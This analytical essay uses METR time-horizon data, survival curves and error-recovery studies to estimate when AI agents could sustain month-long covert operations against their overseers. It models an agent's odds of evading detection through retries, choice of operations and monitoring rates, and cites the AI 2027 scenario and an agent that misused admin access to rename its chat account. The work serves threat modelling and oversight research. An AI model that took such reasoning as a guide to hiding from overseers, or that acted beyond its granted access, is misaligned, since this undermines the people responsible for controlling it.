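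Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than 30 hours, which lie beyond the data, should continue the roughly straight relation found among shorter ones. The curve might have another flat stretch or a steep one, and they sketch a hypothetical version with both. Anyone who extrapolates METR's trend to a month is predicting both that AI ability will keep rising at its present rate and that a doubling from 80 hours to 160 will require as much extra ability as a doubling from 8 hours to 16.

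The time it takes to reach a month-long horizon depends heavily on the second prediction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 3.4 doublings from 16 hours to a month take about a year. At the same rate of improvement, they would take two years if each required twice as much extra ability as the earlier doublings, or six months if each required half as much.

The decomposition argument predicts a flat stretch. If a project of several months is a series of week-long pieces plus some planning, then tasks of a week and tasks of three months should be about equally difficult for an AI, except that the longer tasks offer more chances to fail. An AI that reached a one-week horizon would then soon reach a three-month one. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that this can happen somewhere on the scale, but is not evidence that it happens at a week. If long projects need skills that short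 ones do not, a steep stretch is just as possible.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results helps to explain why METR's trend has looked so regular. Each of their models estimates an ability score, α, for every AI without first converting it into hours. When they rescaled the α scores from the fuller model to fit METR's chart, the two sets of numbers were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability on this suite even where its conversion into human time is wrong. For forecasts of covert operations, the finding that ability has risen steadily is more dependable than the claim that a certain level of ability corresponds to a month of work, because nobody has tested that claim on tasks that long.

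A covert operation could also be far harder than honest work of the same length. The fuller model would represent this as a large deviation for the whole family of covert tasks. The model can use only the 79 families in METR's suite to estimate how much families usually differ. If none of these requires an agent to hide its purpose from the people who assigned the work, the variation among them is weak evidence of how hard hiding would be.

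### How messy the tasks are

To study how features other than length affect difficulty, Kwa and colleagues at METR scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a benchmark, giving one point for each feature present. The features included the possibility of an irreversible mistake, a limited resource, an environment that changes while the agent works, something in the environment that would exploit poor choices, and the lack of a way for the agent to check its own results. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8.

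A months-long covert operation would probably score at least 10 for messiness. Agent-4's steering of Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is an example. Agent-4 cannot restart the investigation if it makes a bad impression. Its surroundings change as the safety team learns more, and the team will use any slip against it. It has no explicit statement of what counts as suspicious and no reliable way to check whether it has aroused suspicion. It must also seek out information, and nobody has been in its situation before. Such an operation would be longer and messier than anything METR has tested.

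The 16 features cover some of the added demands of a covert operation better than others. They cover unobserved errors well, with features for irreversible mistakes, missing means of verification and situations where it is hard to tell what would have happened otherwise. They cover secrecy only in part. A task can earn a point for having an opponent who exploits weak play, but beating an opponent in the open is different from keeping one unaware of the contest. No feature specifically covers memory across sessions. An operation's messiness score would therefore leave out some of what makes the operation hard.

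Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. This is direct evidence against assuming that agents would have the same time horizon on covert work as on the task suite. They also found that performance had improved at a similar pace on the messier and the less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is METR's best reply to the criticism that its suite is too clean, and it supports the idea that agents reach a given time horizon on messy tasks after a fixed delay.

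The reply covers a narrow range of tasks, though. Their messiness scores average 3.2 and reach at most 8, so even the messier tasks are fairly clean. If performance rises equally fast on tasks with two messy features and tasks with five, it may well do so on tasks with seven. But this is much weaker evidence about an operation with 12, especially one with an opponent.

Nathan Witkin makes the strongest general criticism of the task sample. He calls METR's tasks contrived and concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will bring mass automation or catastrophe. He cites METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring restricts the form of the solutions and reduces the need for sensible value judgements. Later work by METR supports him on this point, because agents perform substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

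Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. Most did attend universities ranked among the world's top 100. But this objection matters less for forecasts than the one about unrealistic tasks, because an error that scales all the human times equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler calculated a 2.3-fold shift in horizons, which is 1.2 doublings, or four months of progress at the faster pace and eight at the slower.

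The reanalysis identifies one way the choice of people could distort the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and true progress would be faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR. Leaving out failed human attempts also lowers the overall level of the horizons, because when a person gives up after ten hours, that is evidence the task can take longer. Counting such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Witkin is right on these points that METR's figures are imprecise, but the errors could as easily make AI look weaker than it is.

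His complaint about unrealistic tasks is harder to answer, and Kwa's note adds a reason to take it seriously. METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that some selection bias may remain. A suite of month-long tasks built this way would leave out those that seemed hopeless for AI or impossible to score. An agent with a one-month horizon on that suite would have a 50% chance of completing the sort of month-long task that evaluators can build, which is unlikely to include a covert operation against an attentive company.

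METR's measurements still provide some evidence about covert operations, because these involve a good deal of programming and research, and agents that could not do the technical work would fail however well they hid. A short horizon on METR's tasks is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent could not carry out an operation with a long, indivisible technical part, but a long horizon is much weaker evidence that it could.

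### How much horizons differ between kinds of work

Covert work may be a different domain from software engineering, with its own horizon. Horizons can differ greatly between domains. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, roughly a sixtieth of its software horizon on TH1.0.

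A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If covert work lagged behind software by as much as visual computer use did, and the gap stayed the same, a one-month covert horizon would be 8.7 to 10 doublings away from the May 2026 level. It would arrive between December 2028 and May 2029 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or between mid-2031 and early 2032 with a doubling time of seven months. Nobody has measured the gap for covert work, and it could be smaller or larger. But if the trend carried over, even a very large gap would delay month-long covert operations by years rather than decades.

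In some domains, human time may not be a useful measure of difficulty. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. Yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's chance of success, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. When METR applied its method to questions about videos, it found only a weak relation between human time and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

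If covert tasks were like these, a "covert horizon" would mean little, because an agent might succeed at some operations that would take a person weeks and fail at others that would take an afternoon, depending on who was watching and what records the system kept. A forecaster would learn more by asking which obstacles an agent could overcome than by asking how many hours of work it could do.

The trend might also differ between domains. METR reports similar exponential growth in the domains it examined, which is the main evidence that a gap in level can stay constant. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, so developers can use such problems directly for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that there may not have been the same speed-up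 on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It found no acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

Kwa makes a similar point about METR's own suite. Any task that a program can score can also become a training exercise, and developers train their models extensively on such exercises. To avoid overstating what models can do in real work, he writes, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the AI companies' training exercises, which is hard.

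This affects which doubling time a forecaster should use. Suppose ordinary horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months because developers can train on scored tasks, while covert ability doubles every seven months because nobody can easily train an agent to stay unnoticed for weeks. Suppose also, generously, that both horizons started at 16 hours in May 2026. By February 2028, when the ordinary horizon reached six months, the covert one would be about 135 hours, less than one working month. Some parts of covert work might improve faster. For example, avoiding detection is a normal part of attacking a computer network, and a cybersecurity exercise can give an immediate signal when a defender raises the alarm. Misleading a colleague over several months gives no such signal until the deception fails.

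## Statistical models: from even odds over hours to success over months

A time horizon is one point on the curve of an agent's success rate against task length: the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Forecasting month-long operations requires the success rate on much longer tasks, where METR has no data. Several curves pass through the same point and fit METR's results about equally well. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, these curves give chances of completing a month of work that range from less than one in a thousand to more than one in eight.

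### Hazard rates

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far. The philosopher Toby Ord applies this idea to METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), treating an attempt at a task as surviving until the agent makes a fatal mistake. Time is measured by how long the work would take a human.

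Ord began with the simplest assumption, a constant hazard rate. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with even odds of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success. Ord's suggested mechanism is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

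The constant-hazard curve has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and Ord judged that it fitted roughly as well overall. It fitted the human results less well. People in METR's data succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. People may be better than AI models at correcting their errors. Ord also pointed out that pooling strong and weak performers produces a slow decline in success even if each of them has a constant hazard.

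Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, let the hazard change as a task goes on. He used the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter κ:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard falls with progress through the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The value for people was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but κ showed no clear trend.

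In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord revised his earlier view, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and putting their typical κ at about 0.6. His earlier model was therefore too pessimistic about tasks longer than the horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks.

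METR's own formula gives a third curve, the log-logistic. With natural logarithms, it can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Jacob Hilton's forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a mechanism that would make success fall with task length along a log-logistic curve with a slope β of 1. In this model, an agent's success depends on the hardest subtask, and longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard one. The task and the agent are each assigned a set of random numbers, with more numbers for longer tasks and abler agents. The agent succeeds if the highest number is in its set. Hilton checked METR's original fits and found slopes of 0.7 to 1.1 for models and 0.56 for people.

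Hilton accepts that both mechanisms are too simple. Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Covert operations could resemble either. An operation is closer to Hilton's mechanism if it depends on breaking into a single well-guarded server, and closer to Ord's if it depends on telling a hundred consistent lies.

### One horizon, three forecasts

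In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours. The figure is an example here, not a record, since Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid further improvement in November. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times that horizon. On the exponential curve, the chance of success halves 10.4 times. On the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, it halves 10.4^0.6 times, or about 4.1. On the log-logistic curve with an illustrative slope of 0.8, the odds against success are 10.4^0.8 to 1, or about 6.5 to 1.

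| Curve | 16 hours | 167 hours (one month) | 1,000 hours (six months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50% | 0.07% | Effectively zero |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 (agents) | 50% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 (people) | 50% | 19% | 4% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 50% | 13% | 3.5% |

At one month, the forecasts for agents differ by a factor of about 180. At six months, even the two that allow for a slow decline differ by a factor of more than 100.

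The data do not strongly favour either the Weibull or the log-logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven. METR tried about ten alternatives and tested how well each predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The Weibull and most of the logistic versions did similarly well, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. The fits agree in the middle of the range, where most of the information lies. METR notes that the data hardly constrain a strong model's curve beyond the suite's 30-hour limit.

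For older models, tasks ten times as long as the model's horizon are well within the suite's range. But for GPT-4, such a task takes about half an hour, and the shape of a model's success curve over half an hour is poor evidence about its shape over a month. The evidence is weaker still because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which could make a model's curve look flatter in that range than it would elsewhere.

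Some evidence from real work suggests that success rates decline slowly as tasks get longer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate in October was 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With a constant hazard, the rate on the longer tasks would have been about 21%. The comparison is rough because researchers may give agents the long tasks that suit them best.

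The forecast depends on the curve's parameters as well as its type. Slopes for the ten strongest models on METR's newer suite, TH1.1, run from about 0.6 to 1.0, which would put the log-logistic forecast for one month between 9% and 19%. The horizon estimate is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the publicly available tasks. METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that correcting for errors in the recorded task lengths might lower the horizon by 25% to 40%. If the agent's true horizon were eight hours instead of 16, its chance of completing a month's work would fall from 6% to 1.4% on the Weibull curve and from 13% to 8% on the log-logistic.

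The three curves' estimates get closer as horizons grow. After two more doublings, the agent's successor would have a 64-hour horizon, and the curves would give it a 16%, 29% and 32% chance of completing a month's work (167 hours). At a 167-hour horizon, they all give 50% by definition. The date at which an agent has even odds on month-long tasks therefore depends on the trend and not on the choice of curve, provided that each generation lengthens the horizons at all success rates by the same factor. Ord notes that Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days, which gives this assumption some support. The choice of curve matters before that date, when success is unlikely but many agents might be able to try.

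### Whether failure becomes less likely within a task

METR's curves compare different tasks and don't follow any one task as it goes on, so they don't show whether the hazard falls within a task. If it did, an agent that had got through the first few weeks of a long operation would probably get through the rest.

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Its half-life is 100 hours on the easy ones and one hour on the hard ones, and both hazards are constant. Its average success rate falls from 75% on one-hour tasks to 47% on ten-hour tasks, but only to 44% on twenty-hour tasks. Although the hazard on each task is constant, it appears to drop sharply after the first few hours because the agent has by then failed nearly all the hard tasks, and most of those remaining are easy.

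Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how far this confusion extends. He shows that when tasks can differ freely in difficulty, a log-logistic curve puts only a lower limit on w, the shape of the hazard within a task. A w of 1 again means a constant hazard, and higher values mean a rising one. A curve with slope β is compatible with any w of at least β, so the log-logistic curve in the table above, with its slope of 0.8, could come from tasks whose hazards fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply. The same holds for Hamilton's fits, where a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 shows only that w is at least 0.6. The preprint, dated November 2026, has a single author, who says AI assistants did much of the derivation and that he checked the proofs himself.

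Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the hazard rises steeply within a task, the agent nearly always succeeds when the task is shorter than some cut-off specific to that task and nearly always fails when it is longer, so two runs will usually have the same result. If the hazard is constant or falling, luck matters more and the results will differ more often.

In Zhao's model, two runs both succeed on tasks of length t as often as a single run succeeds on tasks 2^(1/w) times as long. If single runs follow the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 and succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, two runs will both succeed on 33% of those tasks if w is 0.8, 36% if the hazard is constant (w = 1), and 43% if w is 2. The figure would be 25% if every task had the same even odds, and 50% if the agent always succeeded on half the tasks and always failed on the rest.

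Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs. The table shows how many of the strongest models (those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes) had a 95% interval for w entirely above 1, which would indicate a rising hazard.

| Runs compared | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

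Runs launched together may agree because they shared a faulty server or because the model made nearly the same choices each time, and this agreement would look like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches guards against this error. On this comparison, the older suite, TH1.0, gives a clear result for all five models. In TH1.1, only five of the ten strongest models had enough runs in separate batches, and the result was clear for three of those five.

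The result disappears from TH1.1 when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Zhao names two possible reasons, a different mix of tasks and errors in the recorded times, but could not confirm either. The restriction also discards most of the longest tasks, whose human times METR mostly estimated. The lack of a clear result is therefore weak evidence that hazards are constant, but it means the case for rising hazards depends partly on METR's estimates of how long tasks take.

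The method also needs assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data. For any given task, runs from different batches must be independent. Difficulty must vary as much among long tasks as among short ones, METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not distort the comparison, and the overall curve must be log-logistic. Interpreting w as something that happens during a task also requires assuming that a ten-hour task behaves like the first ten hours of a longer one, but METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, a w above 1 might only mean that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs to do it.

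Still, none of Zhao's main analyses found a model whose hazard clearly fell within tasks. Hamilton's and Ord's result is best read as describing how success varies across METR's tasks. It gives no good reason to expect that an agent one month into a covert operation has passed the period when it is most likely to fail. Zhao suggests that to find out whether hazard falls within a task, researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths, repeat each run, and insert errors to see whether the agent recovers.

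### Several steps in a row

A catastrophe scenario usually needs several steps to succeed one after another. The chance that they all succeed is the product of each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Five steps at 50% each give an overall chance of 3%, and five at 80% give 33%. For even odds overall, each of the five steps would need an 87% chance.

Forecasters often estimate the chance of success at each step and multiply, which treats the steps as independent. This can be badly wrong, because the same cause may help an agent with every step. GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing results on tasks near its horizon show this pattern. Suppose there is an even chance that an agent's abilities suit a given five-step operation. If they do, it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and if they don't, 5%. Each step taken alone has a 50% chance of success, so multiplying gives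 a 3% chance that all five succeed, but the actual chance is about 39%. Careless overseers or an unmonitored server could link the steps in the same way.

Links between steps can also work against the agent, because each success may leave traces, use up access or alert the overseers, making the next step harder. If the chances of success at five successive steps were 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the whole operation would succeed about once in 800 attempts.

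The choice of curve also determines whether it matters how a forecaster divides up the work. On the exponential curve, a month of work has a 0.07% chance of success whether it is treated as one task or as ten tasks of 16.7 hours each. On the log-logistic curve, the chance is 13% for a single month-long task but 0.08% for ten independent 16.7-hour tasks, each with a 49% chance. The single-task figure is higher because an agent that can do the early parts of a task is probably suited to the rest, and multiplying the chances of separate pieces leaves that out.

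Even if a long project is just a series of short ones, an agent whose time horizon is about as long as one piece is unlikely to complete the project if the pieces fail for unrelated reasons. To have even odds of completing ten pieces, the agent would need about a 93% chance on each. Dividing the work therefore helps most when the agent is already highly reliable on tasks as long as one piece, or can notice that a piece has failed and redo it. In a covert operation, noticing the failure and hiding the repair are both part of the difficulty.

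### Horizons at 99%

If an operation has 100 points where one mistake would end it, an agent that handles each point correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through them all. At 99.9%, the chance rises to 90%. For such an operation, the 50% time horizon is much less relevant than the length of task an agent can complete almost every time.

Nobody can measure that length reliably yet. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human times are harder to obtain. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result far more, since a flawless agent scores only 99% if a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible. Hamilton estimates that telling the Weibull and logistic curves apart at failure rates of about one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while TH1.1 has 228.

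The curves also diverge on short tasks, so extrapolating from the 50% horizon doesn't solve the problem. If an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours, its 99% horizon is 14 minutes on the exponential curve, three minutes on the log-logistic with a slope of 0.8, and 50 seconds on the Weibull with κ = 0.6. For the curves as fitted, Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic's, a wider gap than in this example. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain".

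METR's curve is sensitive to easy tasks in another way. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

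METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. If so, agents would reach high reliability on tasks of a given length some time after they reach even odds. On Ord's original exponential model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. It would reach any given length about four years later if horizons double every seven months, and just under two years later if they double every 3.6 months. The delay is longer on the log-logistic and Weibull curves. Successors to the example agent would need 9.5 doublings to do a month's work with 99% reliability on the exponential curve, 11.7 on the log-logistic and 13.6 on the Weibull. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take between just under three years and about four.

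The ranking of the curves therefore reverses when the question changes from success by luck to dependable success. The exponential gives today's agents by far the lowest chance of completing a month-long operation by luck, but it implies the earliest date at which their successors could do so dependably.

### Trying again

A low chance per attempt may not offer much protection against an agent that can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 13% chance each time needs five tries for better than even odds of succeeding at least once, and an agent with a 6% chance needs twelve. A company may run thousands of copies of a model, any of which might try. On this view, the difference between 0.07% and 13% in the tail of the curve matters more than the fact that both are well below half.

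Attempts at the same operation are unlikely to be independent, though. Repeated runs of a task usually agree, so an agent that has failed once will probably fail again for the same reason. Most of the benefit of trying again therefore comes from trying something different. By a rough calculation using Zhao's model, if the hazard rises within tasks with w = 2, a second attempt at a month-long task raises the chance of at least one success from 13% to 16%. Independent attempts would raise it to 25%.

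Failures also have consequences. In METR's evaluations, each run begins in a fresh environment, and the agent pays nothing for earlier failures. A failed covert attempt may alert the overseers, who can then shut the agent down, retrain it or tighten its permissions. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, is discovered with probability e, and otherwise fails unnoticed, leaving the agent free to try again. If discovery ends all further attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is

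p / (p + e)

however long the agent is prepared to continue. The table applies this formula to the one-month figures, generously treating the attempts as independent.

| Curve | One attempt | Overseers notice 1 failure in 10 | Overseers notice half of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.07% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 6% | 39% | 11% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 13% | 60% | 23% |

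Persistence therefore helps an agent a great deal if its failures mostly go unnoticed, but rather little if they are often seen. Better monitoring can offset a considerable increase in ability. On these figures, an agent with a 13% chance of success per attempt whose overseers notice half its failures is less likely to succeed eventually than an agent with a 6% chance whose overseers notice one in ten. The formula counts only discovery through a failed attempt, so including the detection hazard, which builds up over calendar time even when the work is going well, would lower all the figures further.

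Discovery might not end every attempt. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a company finds strong evidence against its model and keeps using it. Another company running the same model might never hear of the incident. But copies of a model share aims and habits, so overseers who catch one have good reason to suspect the rest, and they can learn from the failure what to look for.

A patient agent can also choose its operation, an advantage that none of these curves represent. METR assigns the tasks, including some that the agent can never do. An agent that could recognise those in advance would attempt only the tasks it was good at, and wait if there were none. Its chance of success might then be far above the curve, with the same time horizon. This is the best reason to doubt that a low average success rate on month-long tasks would make month-long operations safe to ignore. The size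 of the advantage depends on how well the agent can judge its chances before it acts, including the chance that somebody is watching. Time horizons do not measure this ability.

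## Controlled experiments on errors that nobody points out

METR's tasks usually give an agent feedback, such as a failing test, but an agent running a covert operation may not learn of a mistake until its overseers act on it. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence about such operations only if agents also find and fix errors that nobody points out.

Some of these errors are much easier to find than others. An agent can find a wrong total by adding the figures again, but if it has left an entry in a log it doesn't know about, it has nothing to recheck. Most of the controlled experiments test errors like the wrong total, where the agent already has what it needs to find the mistake. An agent that fails these tests would probably do worse in a covert operation, but one that passes them might still miss the log entry.

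### Whether one mistake leads to more

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how long a language model can carry out a plan it is given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nobody told the model whether its totals were right, but it could still see the dictionary and all the earlier words.

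Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of having made at least one mistake.

If a model has a constant accuracy p on each step and never corrects itself, its success rate falls to s after

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

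steps. An accuracy of 99% gives even odds at 69 steps, and 99.9% gives even odds at 693. Small gains in accuracy can thus produce large gains in length, which is how Sinha and colleagues reconcile slowing progress on short tests with METR's exponential trend. But 15 steps at even odds implies an average accuracy of about 95.5%, well below Qwen3-32B's accuracy at the start. The model was getting worse as it went along.

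The model's accuracy might have fallen over successive turns because it had more text to read, or because it was continuing a pattern of its own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1, so length accounted for some of the decline. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, called "self-conditioning".

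Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have the problem, and could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, whereas R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. An apparently basic weakness of language models on long tasks had therefore disappeared from the leading models by 2025, which favours extrapolation.

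However, a model can be unaffected by its earlier mistakes without repairing them. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total is wrong. A model can therefore make one mistake, score perfectly on every later step, and still finish with the wrong answer. Similarly, an agent in a covert operation could copy a corrupt file and then carry on competently for weeks without fixing it.

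### Making the same task longer

METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of content. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens a task in controlled steps. It defines a task's length as the fewest useful actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, takes eight. A short task still counts as short if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at the same point.

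HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. In operating-system and database tasks, it adds necessary steps, such as another permission check or filter. In web and simulated robot tasks, it combines several separate jobs into one, and the agent must also keep later jobs from undoing earlier ones. By METR's definition, combining separate jobs does not make a task longer, so the web and robot results mainly measure how well agents keep track of several goals.

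Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Performance fell with length in all four domains, but the number of steps at which it broke down varied greatly. An agent controlling a simulated robot might reliably move one block but fail completely at three moves in sequence, while web agents could cope with similar numbers of steps. A count of actions, like a count of human hours, therefore gives no common scale of difficulty for different kinds of work.

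As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint given at the start, also became the dominant causes of failure. In some failures, the agent missed a signal. In one example, a system refused an agent's command for lack of permission, and the agent carried on as if the command had worked. In another, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer had finished. A language model classified the failures. Its labels agreed well with human labels on 40 runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the human annotators agreed less well with one another (κ = 0.61). The exact mix of causes is therefore less certain than the decline in performance.

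*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks of increasing length. In three of the tasks, the agent received a stream of instructions to keep several account balances, track the value of one variable among distractions, or make a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, the agent followed a hidden chain, inspecting each item to find the next, so it could not plan the route in advance. The table gives the success rates on the fourth task.

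| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
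| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models never failed at two steps, and none succeeded more than a third of the time at sixteen. The rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per entry. With so few runs, a measured rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 58%, and chance may explain why Qwen2.5-7B seems to improve between four steps and sixteen. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The table shows how abruptly success rates can drop just past the lengths a test covers, but it is poor evidence of the length at which current agents' rates would drop.

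Mittal also varied how much of the earlier conversation the models could see in the three instruction tasks. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by just over a third. With a shortened history and a summary of the current state, each doubling cut them by half. A long context was therefore not the main cause of the decline, and removing text made the decline steeper. This is consistent with the results of Sinha and colleagues, who replaced wrong answers in the history with right ones, whereas Mittal's shortened history also lost useful information. An agent that kept few notes for fear of leaving evidence would be in a similar position to the models with the shortened history.

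In longer runs, accuracy per step averaged 58% in the first third and 44% in the last. This drop may not mean that the hazard rose. If a step counts as correct only when the model's answer matches the true one, a single early mistake can make every later answer wrong, and accuracy would fall even if the model were no more likely to make a new mistake late in the run. Sinha and colleagues count steps in a way that avoids this ambiguity.

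Mittal concludes that collapse on long enough tasks is a mathematical certainty, because no model reached perfect per-step reliability on any task that was hard for it. This follows only if agents never repair their errors. The paper's projections also need caution. From an average per-step reliability of 61%, Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks, but a model with a 61% chance of success at every step would complete eight steps only 2% of the time. Averaging over very reliable and very unreliable combinations of model and task could produce the higher figures, but such an average would not predict how any particular agent's success declines as tasks get longer.

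### Where errors enter and what agents do about them

It is easy to see when an error occurs in a synthetic task, but in realistic work somebody has to find it afterwards. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required web research. For each run they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it that appeared before the run failed, and any attempt to repair it.

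Faults entered at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible result was 67% of the run. In 72% of runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later.

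They illustrate the problem with a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It used its administrator access to the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the account still had the wrong name. In a covert operation, a change like this would leave a lasting trace in a system that other people use, and returning the agent to an earlier state would not remove it.

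Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough to fix the fault in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Wang, Wen and colleagues think that other controls would address more of the faults, including an independent judge that reads the evidence the agent neglected, and regular checks of the agent's beliefs against its surroundings. An honest agent could use both freely, but a covert agent could not use its overseers as the judge, and another copy of the same model might share its blind spots.

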